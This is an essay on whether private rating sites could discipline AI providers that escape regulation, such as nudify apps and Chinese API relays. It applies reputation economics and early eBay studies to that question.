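# Can Private Rating Sites Govern AI Providers That Escape Regulation?

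## Which AI providers escape regulation, and what would a rating site have to do instead?

When people buy from strangers, public authorities protect them by licensing, inspecting and fining sellers and by letting customers sue. Reputation also gives buyers some protection. They tell one another how a seller treated them, and websites gather those reports, run their own tests and warn against cheats. In most trades the two kinds of protection overlap, so it is hard to tell which keeps a seller honest. But a few markets, including early online trade, darknet drug markets and offshore betting, grew up with little or no public protection, and parts of the market for artificial intelligence (AI) now resemble them.

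An unregulated AI provider is a seller of AI services that no public authority effectively supervises. Many of these sellers break existing laws, but they still count as unregulated if nobody can find them or if those with the power to act don't bother. A rating site is a body separate from the seller that tests, ranks, certifies or blacklists sellers. How much a rating site would have to make up for depends on why oversight failed.

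### Four ways out of reach

Some operators are anonymous, most plainly those behind "undressing" or "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), counted 181 such websites, which together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. A privacy setting hid the owner's name in the public registration record for 144 of the domains. Britain made supplying these tools a crime in an act that received royal assent on 29 April 2026, so the main difficulty there is now finding the defendant. San Francisco sued a group of undressing sites in August 2024. Eleven of them have since shut down, at least in California, but Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reported that in February 2026 the city was still trying to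 deliver the court papers to one defendant.

Other sellers are based abroad. Several capable image models are free to download, and anyone who runs a copy can remove the safeguards. A business that sells access to such a copy can choose which country or countries to operate from. The clearest documented case is again an undressing site, one of the busiest that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined. The company behind it is registered in England, where its details include a home address in Norwich, and in Belize, while its terms of service specify Estonian law. One entity collects customers' money and another provides the service. A customer seeking a refund would first have to work out which entity owes it, and then in which country to ask for it.

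Relays are the main example of unlicensed sellers. Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and GPT, do not officially support users in mainland China. A relay is an unofficial reseller that fills this gap by passing customers' requests to an AI model it claims to offer. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens*, Qian (2026) describes how a server outside China takes a developer's request, forwards it to Anthropic as if it came from the server's own location, and sends back the answer. The developer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, sometimes as little as a tenth of the official price. Chinese rules require AI services to file with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. Qian writes that most relays skip this and go unpunished, though the risk grows with the size of the business.

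In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays operate "without proper qualification and with weak security controls" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms and take care of their users' data, which leaves much of the checking to the buyer.

Finally, a seller may offer something that no rule quite covers. One example is companion apps, which are chatbots that people use as a friend or confidant, and sometimes as a therapist. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society, describes developers who deliberately present such products as wellness or "companionship" tools so that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not class them as medical devices. Some US states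 have passed laws on apps for friendship, but these laws do not cover mental health care, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (2025).

Lawyers disagree about how much the label achieves. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2026), discussing OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, argues that a maker's stated purpose for a product cannot by itself prevent FDA regulation. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought an enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider. *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as the first of its kind. Companion apps therefore may not belong among the providers that escape regulation. The larger makers can be identified and located, so a state can act against them if it finds a suitable law. They escape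 advance approval more than they escape the courts.

### Many servers, few names

The best figures are for relays. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for relays in the published code of academic papers. Among 2,113 papers from two 2024 AI conferences, they found 92 projects that called a commercial language model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Twenty-one of the 92 sent requests to a relay, which the researchers call a "shadow API". They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same addresses, added any new ones they found, and repeated the search until no more turned up.

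That gave them 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Only one service had a valid company registration, through the filing China requires of internet content providers. Four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a shadow API only if it bypassed the official provider's regional limits, sold access on its own credentials and did not document its upstream route. This excludes lawful middlemen such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models and discloses where it sends each request. The sample of seventeen is small and skewed, since it contains only services that academics used and then left visible in their code. More obscure relays are probably no more open about their owners than the popular ones, but nobody seems to have checked.

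Counts of servers are far higher. In September 2026 the security firm Team Cymru published a scan of the internet for relay software. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China...*, reports that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that its tally later grew to more than 80,000. Some reports round the first figure to 10,000 or 10,800.

Neither is a count of sellers, and the number of businesses involved is unknown. One operator can run many servers, and Team Cymru found 304 relays in a single cluster. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies also run such software for ordinary reasons, such as storing repeated queries to save money. The scan may also miss sellers. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, sub2api and Claude Relay Service, whereas 11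 of the 17 services in the academic audit ran on a different family of software.

Even an identifiable relay may only be reselling access it buys from others. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes relays that buy their access from "account pools", which in turn buy from account merchants. Customers see only the relay, and its suppliers can change without notice. The payment method can also leave customers with little recourse. Chainalysis, in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accept cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are tokens with a value pegged to an ordinary currency. A bank can sometimes reverse a card payment for a cheated customer, but a customer who pays in stablecoins mostly depends on the seller's willingness to give a refund.

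### The jobs a rating site would inherit

Ranchordás (2018), in *Online Reputation and the Regulation of Information Asymmetries in the Platform Economy*, lists the state's usual tools as licences and permits, periodic inspections, product liability rules and sanctions. She notes that traders relied on reputation long before these tools existed, and she leaves open whether online ratings can replace them in managing consumers' risks. Her examples, such as Airbnb and eBay, are platforms where an identifiable company runs the rating system and a government can reach that company. The question is harder for an anonymous relay. Her list should also include making sellers disclose what buyers need to know and protecting people who never bought anything.

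| Job | What a regulator can do | What a rating site would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Screen entrants | Refuse a licence before the first sale | Vet new sellers and steer buyers away from untested ones |
| Force disclosure | Order a seller to name its owners, suppliers and data practices | Coax the facts out of the seller, or infer them from outside |
| Inspect | Demand records and visit without warning | Buy the service like any customer and test what arrives |
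| Punish | Fine, suspend or prosecute | Publish a bad rating and hope that buyers leave |
| Compensate victims | Order refunds, or let courts award damages | Arrange for someone to hold money that the seller cannot touch |
| Protect people who are not customers | Ban a harmful product even if its buyers like it | Mark a seller down for harm that its customers do not mind |

A rating site's one real advantage over a regulator is that it can test an anonymous relay in any country with only an account and some money, whereas an official inspector needs a name, an address and a legal power to enter. But a rating site can't close a business as a regulator can, and almost everything in the right-hand column works by changing what buyers believe and where they spend. Influencing buyers may be enough when a relay keeps breaking down, because its customers also want the breakdowns to stop.

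It is much less promising for the last row. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* covers a lawsuit by a 17-year-old from New Jersey, who alleges that a classmate used the app ClothOff to turn a beach photo from her Instagram into a fake nude. She was never a customer, so she had no purchase to review, and the better the app worked, the more it harmed her.

### Why buyers cannot just look for themselves

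Economists have names for the ways in which a buyer's ignorance spoils a market, and rating sites exist largely to deal with them.

Adverse selection means that bad sellers crowd out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart before buying. Used cars are the standard example. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000, half are worth $4,000, and only the owners know which is which. A sensible buyer offers the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars stay on sale, and the price falls to $4,000. Zhang and colleagues see the conditions for the same "market for lemons" among relays, because the operator knows where each request goes, while the customer sees only a model's name and a price.

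Moral hazard arises when a seller lowers quality after the sale because the buyer cannot see it. A dog walker paid for an hour, for example, might turn back after twenty minutes because the owner isn't there to check. In the relay trade, the equivalent is model substitution, in which a service charges for one AI model but answers with another, usually cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues found signs of it at some of the services they tested. They also warn that a service that passes a test may behave differently later, which could make a published rating inaccurate.

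The dog's owner could follow the walker one afternoon, but that kind of check doesn't work for a credence quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after use. Free-range eggs taste much like any others, so the person eating them has to trust the box. Ranchordás writes mainly about the easier case of "experience goods", such as a restaurant meal, which the customer can judge afterwards. A relay has both kinds of quality. Customers can judge its speed by using it, but they have to trust what the operator says about keeping copies of their prompts. The Ministry of State Security said that some relays stored user data without adequate encryption.

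Escrow is a partial remedy. A third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery or someone settles the dispute. For example, an online marketplace may hold the payment for a second-hand camera until the parcel arrives. This protects buyers from sellers who send nothing, but it does little about credence qualities, because a buyer who cannot see the fault will confirm delivery and release the money.

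### Reviews, tests, certificates and blacklists

People use the word "rating" for several things. One is the user review, a report or score from someone who says they bought the service. Reviews are cheap and plentiful, and Ranchordás cites a survey in which 82% of US consumers read them before choosing things like hotels and electronics. Some readers prefer them to expert opinion because other customers seem more independent, though she thinks this impression is not always accurate. Reviews are also limited to what a customer can notice.

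Expert tests can go further. Zhang and colleagues mention new platforms that automatically check whether a relay serves the model it advertises, which an ordinary user would struggle to do alone. Simpler measurements are also common. Qian describes community lists that rank the prominent relays by current price and by uptime, the share of time a service is working. A script can easily record both, but they have little to do with honesty. An expert-looking ranking is also not equivalent to a regulator's screening. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills found a review of the "best" mental health chatbots of 2025 that listed 13 brands as useful for emotional support, though the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot as of early February 2026.

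A certificate reduces a test to a yes or no that the seller can display. It has some value if the issuer is independent, rechecks periodically and can revoke it. Several relay-type services have put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but Zhang and colleagues classify such compliance claims as unverifiable.

Blacklists instead name the sellers to avoid, which works only if a seller keeps the same name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue closely studied 28 undressing sites and found at least 12 clusters of domains with signs of a common operator. Operators apparently use several domains partly so that the business can continue if it loses one. Blacklisting a single domain would do such an operator very little harm.

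## How can reputation make a seller honest when no court will?

A seller with one name and steady customers has much more to lose from a blacklist than an operator with spare domains. Economists have worked out how large that loss must be to make a seller who cares only about money behave honestly.

### Future profit against a one-time gain

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that no court enforces any promise about quality, that managers "place no value on honesty per se", and that customers can punish a firm that cheats only by no longer buying from it. They also assume that customers tell one another everything at no cost, so cheating one customer ends all the firm's future sales. The firm stays honest if those sales would earn it more than cheating would.

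For a seller with a steady profit, the condition is:

δh/(1−δ) ≥ G

Here h is the profit an honest seller makes each period, say a week. G is the one-time gain from cheating, on top of that week's honest profit. δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar of next week's profit. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the business may not last until next week. Next week's profit is worth δh today, the following week's is worth δ²h, and so on, so all future honest profits together are worth δh + δ²h + δ³h + … = δh/(1−δ).

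Suppose a provider sells prepaid credit for an AI model. It earns $2,000 a week and holds $60,000 of customers' money, which it could take at any time. Ignore interest, so that only the risk of closure counts. (Interest at 5% a year would lower the first figure below by less than 5%.)

If the provider has a 2% chance each week of being forced to close, δ is 0.98. It can expect another 0.98/0.02 = 49 weeks of business, worth $98,000, so it stays. At a weekly risk of 4%, it can expect only 24 more weeks, worth $48,000, so it runs off with the $60,000. Running off becomes the better choice once the weekly risk exceeds about 3.2%.

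This calculation doesn't include the provider's past conduct. A customer who checked its record the day before it ran would have found a seller that had always delivered. The amount it could take matters a great deal. If an escrow service held $40,000 of the $60,000, the provider would stay until the weekly risk passed 9%. Without escrow, if profits fell to $1,000 a week, even a 2% risk would make running the better choice.

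Klein and Leffler point out that reputation can't keep a seller honest if everyone knows when it will close. In the last week the seller has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who see this coming won't trust it that week. The seller then has no future sales to lose in the week before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the present. Trade can survive if everyone knows the seller will close some day but nobody knows when. Customers are presumably worst off if only the seller knows the date.

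### Why honesty needs a profit margin

The condition also fails if h is zero, and textbook competition pushes h roughly to zero. Klein and Leffler find that a firm always does better by cheating when price just covers the cost of good quality. Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than cost, and Klein and Leffler liken the extra to "protection money". They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because they were entrusted with precious metals.

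High margins attract competitors, who can't undercut existing sellers because customers would distrust a lower price. They compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm is caught cheating, such as a costly sign, an advertising campaign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. This spending works like a deposit. A relay that runs the same software as thousands of others has probably spent very little on such things.

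*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) treats the margin as the seller's return on building a good name. The working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price that keeps a seller honest as c + r(c − c₀), where c is the cost of good quality, c₀ the cost of the worst quality the seller could get away with, and r the seller's discount rate per period.

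Suppose a relay spends $10 a month to serve a customer with the advertised model and $2 with a cheap substitute, and r is 5% a month. The honest price is $10.40. A newcomer has no record, so a customer pays it only $2 in the first month, and it loses $8 by supplying the advertised model. The margin of 40 cents in each later month is worth $8 at that discount rate, so the newcomer just recovers its loss.

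Slow detection raises the price needed to keep a seller honest. If customers have only a one-in-ten chance each month of noticing a substitution, the margin in Shapiro's formula must be ten times as large, and the price rises to $14. A minimum quality standard would lower that price by limiting how much a seller can save by cheating, but an unregulated market has no inspector to enforce one.

On this theory, the steep discounts that Qian found at some relays are a weak warning. A relay may have found a cheap supply, and Klein and Leffler accept that customers who don't know a seller's costs cannot infer much from its price.

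### A judge without police

In a large market, somebody has to collect news of cheating and pass it on. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how this could work among medieval merchants, and is probably the closest thing economics has to a theory of rating sites. The model is set at the Champagne fairs, a centre of European commerce in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where a merchant could sell poor goods and leave before the buyer noticed.

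In the model no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody sees how anyone else has behaved. Left to themselves, they all cheat. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records and settles disputes but has no power to seize goods or jail anyone. Each deal goes as follows:

1. Each trader pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid fine.
2. If either has one, or if either failed to ask, the honest course is to refuse the deal. Otherwise they trade.
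3. A trader who was cheated can complain, at his own expense, but only if he asked in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and, if the complaint is true, orders the cheat to pay the victim a fine.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal for future partners to find.

Each of these steps costs somebody something, and much of the benefit goes to strangers. Traders ask anyway because a trader who doesn't ask can't complain, which makes him an easy target for cheats. Victims complain because they expect to receive the fine, and cheats pay because an unpaid fine shuts them out of all later trade. Paying is worthwhile if the earlier honesty condition holds when G is replaced by the cost of the fine and h by the profit from a trade minus the judge's fee.

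The fine therefore has to be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of complaining, yet small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave. This can work even under harsh conditions. In one of the paper's examples, if an honest trade earns a profit of one, cheating earns seven, the fee is a third, and a complaint costs three. Half of any money the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. With δ at 0.9, a trader can expect nine more trades, each worth two-thirds after the fee, so staying is worth six. Six is therefore the most a cheat would pay to stay. A fine of that size cancels his gain, which is seven minus the one he would have earned honestly, and gives the victim three, just enough to cover the complaint.

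A site that only publishes reviews has about half of this system. It warns the next buyer, but cheated customers get no money for writing reviews. A permanent bad mark also gives the seller no reason to make amends, since paying wouldn't clear it. The judge in the model always finds out the truth, but a site that rates relays has to infer from outside which AI model answered.

A crooked judge might demand money from an honest trader by threatening to report him for an unpaid fine that doesn't exist. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader can do best by refusing and sitting out one deal, because he expects that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time. When he refuses, the judge loses his fee and gains nothing from the threat.

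Refusing is sensible only if future honest trade is valuable enough. Otherwise the trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his next partner and quit. In the example above, a δ of 0.9 is slightly too low to rule this out; it would have to be about 0.91.

A bribe from a guilty trader is a harder problem. If the judge hides an unpaid fine, the trader can cheat again and share the proceeds with the judge, and the next victim doesn't know about the arrangement. Milgrom and colleagues call this the most difficult case and leave it unsolved. This gap matters for a theory of rating sites because a seller planning to cheat may be willing to pay a lot for a clean record.

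The history behind the model is also disputed. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) objects that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated law court. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story of a separate merchants' law a myth. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that those who ran the fairs controlled entry and could imprison a cheat. The reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on this history, but Champagne is poor evidence that such a system ever worked without public enforcement.

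### Traders who knew one another

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, and an agent could easily sell a cargo, understate the price and keep the difference. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) used documents from a Cairo synagogue to argue that the traders formed a "coalition", in which an agent who cheated one member stood to lose the business of them all.

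Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling a fellow Maghribi's money. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) reports that merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped working with him. Abūn complained that an old associate was ashamed even to receive his letters. Greif quotes another historian's finding that he later cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network. The group was evidently much slower to forgive a trader who had answered a charge than to punish one who had been accused.

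A group like this already has much of what a rating site must build. Its members know one another, an expelled agent can't easily return under another name, and the traders share news in letters they would write anyway. These conditions are hard to reproduce among a relay's customers, who mostly don't know one another or the person running the relay.

Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples shows a closed coalition, and that the traders combined reputation with ordinary courts. Greif replies that he never claimed they avoided courts, and that the "court" in Abūn's letter was a place where people gathered, not a court of law. They disagree mainly about how much reputation and the courts each mattered. Even on Greif's account, courts helped reputation work by publicizing misconduct and settling simple debt disputes.

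### What happens when a new name is free?

Klein and Leffler assume in a footnote that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, drop that assumption because creating a new identity online may take only a few keystrokes.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs. Two honest players get 1 each. A player who cheats an honest partner gets 2 while the partner loses 1, and if both cheat, both get nothing. Some players leave each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but a cheat who takes a new name can't be told apart from a newcomer.

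If everybody treats newcomers well, cheaters can escape punishment by changing their names. In principle, players could keep each other honest by threatening to stop cooperating permanently if anyone cheats even once, but a single accidental mistake would then end cooperation across the whole market.

A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it because they will be treated well later. A cheat who changes names is treated as a newcomer again. Real dues are usually milder than in the model. For example, a new seller on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and a newcomer who swaps trading cards by post may have to send their card first.

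Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does significantly better than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this arrangement loses about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Much of the loss falls on honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new names.

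Dues also limit how much money a reputation can protect. The provider in the earlier example weighed $60,000 against all its future profits. Suppose instead that it could reopen the next day under a new name, earn half its usual profit for ten weeks, and then recover fully. Running would then cost it about $10,000, so it would run even with no risk of closure.

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) estimates the dues paid by online drug sellers who had to start again without a rating after their marketplace vanished. Prices and ratings took about three months to recover, and the average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue. Dues of that size might deter a seller from stealing a few thousand dollars, but would hardly deter the theft of $60,000.

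One remedy is to charge an entry fee for each new name. Friedman and Resnick show that this works well if all players are alike. When they differ, a fee high enough to deter the richest cheats keeps out poorer honest players, and a compromise fee may deter only some cheats while still keeping out some honest players.

The two authors prefer to limit each person to one pseudonym. An intermediary checks that an applicant has never had one before, then certifies the new name without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never reads. Buyers would distrust anyone without such a certificate. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) proposes a related scheme for online discussion. But somebody still has to check who the applicant is, and a relay operator hiding from suppliers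 and authorities may not want to apply, or may pay someone else to apply instead.

### Good records that stop mattering

Reputation may not keep a seller honest forever, even if the seller keeps the same name for years. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003) considers buyers who see only noisy signs of how a seller behaves. The buyers think it might be a committed seller that always gives good service, or an ordinary one that does whatever is most profitable. An ordinary seller can profit by imitating a committed one, but the paper proves that it can't do so forever if it wouldn't choose to give good service in a single sale to a buyer who knew it was ordinary.

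A long good record weakens a seller's incentive to stay honest, because buyers learn less from each new sign of its quality. Suppose a relay with 10,000 satisfied reports begins to send one request in fifty to a cheaper model. A user who gets a poor answer will put it down to chance, so the relay loses almost nothing and has little reason to stop. The small lapses accumulate until buyers work out what kind of seller it is, and they then treat it as they would have if they had always known.

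Under perfect monitoring, the first lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. Accuracy also matters when monitoring is imperfect. In an example from the paper, a seller gets 1 per round if buyers distrust it and 2 if they trust it and it behaves well. Suppose a good sign follows good service 90% of the time and bad service 10% of the time. A patient seller that buyers know to be ordinary can then average up to about 1.9. If those figures are 70% and 30%, the most it can average is 1.25. Better testing would recover much of the value of trust, even when buyers know what kind of seller they face.

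A seller's record is useless if a good sign is equally likely whether the seller is honest or not. A customer wondering whether a relay secretly keeps copies of prompts is roughly in that position. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for markets where quality shows at least some of the time. Good firms in those markets end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others.

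Cripps and colleagues' result concerns the long run, and many relays may not last that long. The researchers suggest that reputations could last if buyers kept having new reasons to doubt a seller, for instance because a seller's type can change. A rating site could probably get some of the same effect by giving recent tests much more weight than old ones.

### Predictions to test

If these arguments are right, markets without courts should show several patterns:

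- Sellers should be more likely to run when they hold more of their customers' money, when profits fall or when closure suddenly looks more likely. A long good record shouldn't help much at such moments. If sellers with good records stay whatever the sums involved, something besides profit is keeping them honest.
- Honesty should break down before a closing date that everyone knows.
- Established sellers should earn more than newcomers for the same product. If they don't, a seller loses little by abandoning its name, and ratings can't be doing much to discipline it.
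- Cheating should be most common where buyers are slow to notice. Among relays, that means more secret model substitution than outright failure to answer.
- Victims should report less often when they get nothing back for it. If a rating site sells clean records, some of its keenest customers should be sellers with something to hide.

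## Did ratings keep early online traders honest?

Early eBay is a good place to check some of these predictions, as members of the public sold things there to strangers, who normally paid before delivery. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, followed 1,000 sellers for five months in 1999 and found that 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once. A seller therefore had little to fear from losing a buyer, unless that buyer could warn others.

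### A score with some law behind it

Anyone with a working email address could join eBay and trade under a pseudonym. After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a line of text. eBay counted the different people who had rated a member positively, subtracted the number who had rated them negatively, and showed the result on every item the member listed. Buyers couldn't search for negative comments, so to find them they had to click on the score and scroll through all the comments.

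eBay members kept their ratings when they changed their pseudonym, but they could start with no ratings by registering again with another email address. To make this harder, eBay required sellers from October 1999 to give a credit card number or verify their identity in another way.

Feedback never had to do the whole job. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, note that eBay's policies made a completed auction a binding contract and that a division of the company investigated fraud. The Federal Trade Commission and the FBI also took complaints about online auctions. If a buyer paid and received nothing, eBay would refund up to $200, minus a $25 fee. (A broader money-back guarantee came later.)

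This protection had large gaps. The typical item in Resnick and Zeckhauser's data sold for less than $15, so the fee would have used up the whole refund. Buyers could use escrow, but few did. A San Diego judge dismissed a $100 million class action that six buyers of counterfeit sports memorabilia brought against eBay, because the company wasn't liable for fakes that its members sold. Feedback was probably most of the protection a buyer had on a cheap item, although the police might still pursue a seller who cheated hundreds of people.

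### Half the buyers wrote, and almost none complained

Resnick and Zeckhauser also examined 36,233 sales of items listed in February 1999. Buyers rated the seller in about 52% of them, and 99.1% of those ratings were positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative. The most common complaints in the 111 negative comments were that nothing had arrived after payment (38) and that the seller had backed out or never replied (30). Only 17 concerned an item that was damaged, fake or not as advertised.

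Complaints were rare, but they helped to predict trouble. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that a newcomer had a 1.91% chance of receiving a neutral or negative rating on the next sale. The chance was 0.18% for a seller with 100 positive ratings and no negatives, and 0.53% for a seller with 100 positives and three negatives. eBay would have scored these two sellers 100 and 97, a small gap that obscured a threefold difference in risk. A buyer who used the full record and was willing to skip the riskier half of the listings could have avoided more than four-fifths of the reported problems.

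The two researchers add that feedback might deter cheats even if it worked badly, as long as sellers believed it worked. Few traders knew how rarely buyers complained.

### What was a good name worth?

An established seller may earn more than a newcomer because of better goods, better photographs or quicker replies to emails. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tried to isolate the value of an established name. They worked with a dealer in vintage postcards whose score was above 2,000, with one negative rating. The dealer made up pairs of matching lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new identities with no ratings. He gave every buyer the same service.

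Across 198 usable pairs, 63% of lots sold under the old name and 56% under the new ones. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more when the seller used the old name, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%. Some of the premium may have come from personal experience, since past customers bid more often on lots listed under the old name.

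As the theory predicts, established sellers did seem to earn more for the same product, but the premium on a typical $15 lot was about $1.20. A seller who kept the $15 and mailed nothing would gain at most as much as the premium on about twelve honest sales. The premium is a good reason to stay honest for a dealer who expects to sell thousands more postcards, but it gives little reason to someone planning to leave next month.

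In a second experiment, the team used fictitious accounts to buy from three of the new identities and left each one or two negative ratings, saying the item was not as described. Those sellers then sold 14 of 35 lots, while new sellers without negatives sold 16 of 35, and prices showed no measurable difference. The sample was small, and suspicious buyers may have discounted complaints from accounts with no history. Resnick and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most buyers never clicked past the overall score, which had barely changed. They cite an early version of a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu that found complaints affected prices only after 2003, when eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score.

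The published version, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010), follows individual sellers over time and finds a much stronger reaction. Sellers' sales grew by 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller starting from 100 sales a week would reach 163 after ten weeks of growth, or fall to 43 after ten weeks of decline. Because this was not an experiment, part of the drop may reflect whatever caused the negative rating, such as the seller losing interest in the business.

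A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did far less damage. Resnick and Zeckhauser had guessed that buyers might start "stoning" a seller who already had a negative rating. Sellers may also have tried less hard once they had less of a reputation to protect, as the honesty condition would lead one to expect.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before quitting than their career average. This pattern fits the prediction that sellers become less honest as they get closer to quitting, though some may have been honest sellers driven out by a run of bad ratings.

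### The baseball card experiment

All these studies measure how buyers reacted. Jin and Kato instead wanted to know what buyers received, and chose baseball cards because outside experts can measure their quality. For $6 to $20, a professional grader will score a card's condition from one to ten, seal it in tamper-evident plastic and give it a serial number that anyone can look up. A buyer of an ungraded card sees only the seller's description and perhaps a blurry scan.

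In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card that graders had scored as a ten sold for about $1,450, while ungraded copies that sellers called a ten averaged $94. With that gap in price, any seller who really had a ten would have paid for grading. Even so, over seven months of auctions, buyers paid 33% to 51% more for ungraded cards that sellers described as a nine or ten than for cards they described more modestly.

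Jin and Kato then bought cards themselves, bidding each week on some with the boldest claims and some with middling claims, and sent them to a grader. Their main analysis covers 100 purchases. Four cards never arrived and seven were counterfeit. Nine of these eleven frauds came from the 53 purchases with the boldest claims. Sellers had claimed a nine or better for 66 of the 100 cards, but the grader gave one card a nine and none a ten. Among the genuine cards, those with the boldest claims received an average grade of 7.30, and the rest averaged 7.37.

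Highly rated sellers were less likely to commit fraud by sending a fake card or nothing at all. But when a genuine card arrived, the seller's rating did not predict its condition. The result makes sense, though eleven frauds is a small sample. Every buyer can tell whether a parcel came, but some may need a magnifying glass to see a small flaw on the edge of a card. eBay also pooled ratings from every kind of sale, and buyers rarely commented on the quality of the item. Like a small flaw in a card, model substitution is hard for an AI relay's customers to detect.

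Making a bold claim was also easier than earning a rating. Claiming one extra grade raised an ungraded card's chance of selling more than doubling the seller's score did. A high rating made a sale more likely but didn't raise the price of cards that sold. Inexperienced buyers seem to have been the main targets. Buyers of ungraded cards described as tens had an average score of 81, compared with 222 for buyers of graded cards.

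Two-thirds of the auctions in the study were for graded cards, so much of this market already relied on independent testing to catch problems that feedback missed. Card graders can seal the item they examined, but testers of AI relays cannot.

Some sellers Jin and Kato encountered had built up good records so that they could later defraud buyers. One completed seven auctions honestly, then waited more than three weeks, until eBay's database no longer showed what those items had been. The seller then ran 27 more auctions within a week, 25 of them fraudulent, and abandoned the account. Another reached a score of 128 before a run of 31 negative ratings. eBay gave a rating from a cheap purchase the same weight as one from an expensive sale, so sellers could build such records with very little money.

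### Why honest reviews still misled

eBay's ratings would have made sellers look better than they were even if nobody had posted a false review. Writing a review takes time and mainly benefits later buyers, so a purely selfish buyer wouldn't bother. Resnick and Zeckhauser attribute the high response rate to courtesy, like waving another driver through at a junction. But courteous buyers often leave no review after a bad experience.

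Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated how much this silence concealed. They sorted 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002 by what each side had posted, if anything, and who had posted first, which gave 25 possible patterns. They assumed that traders might keep quiet but wouldn't lie about how a sale had gone, and that bad outcomes usually take longer to settle than good ones. They then worked out which combination of trader satisfaction and reporting habits would best explain the patterns and their timing.

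The first two columns of figures below are their estimates for buyers. The last column applies those estimates to 1,000 sales in which the seller hasn't yet posted anything.

| How the buyer felt | Share of buyers | Chance of saying so | Ratings per 1,000 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% | 534 |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% | 5 |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% | 6 |

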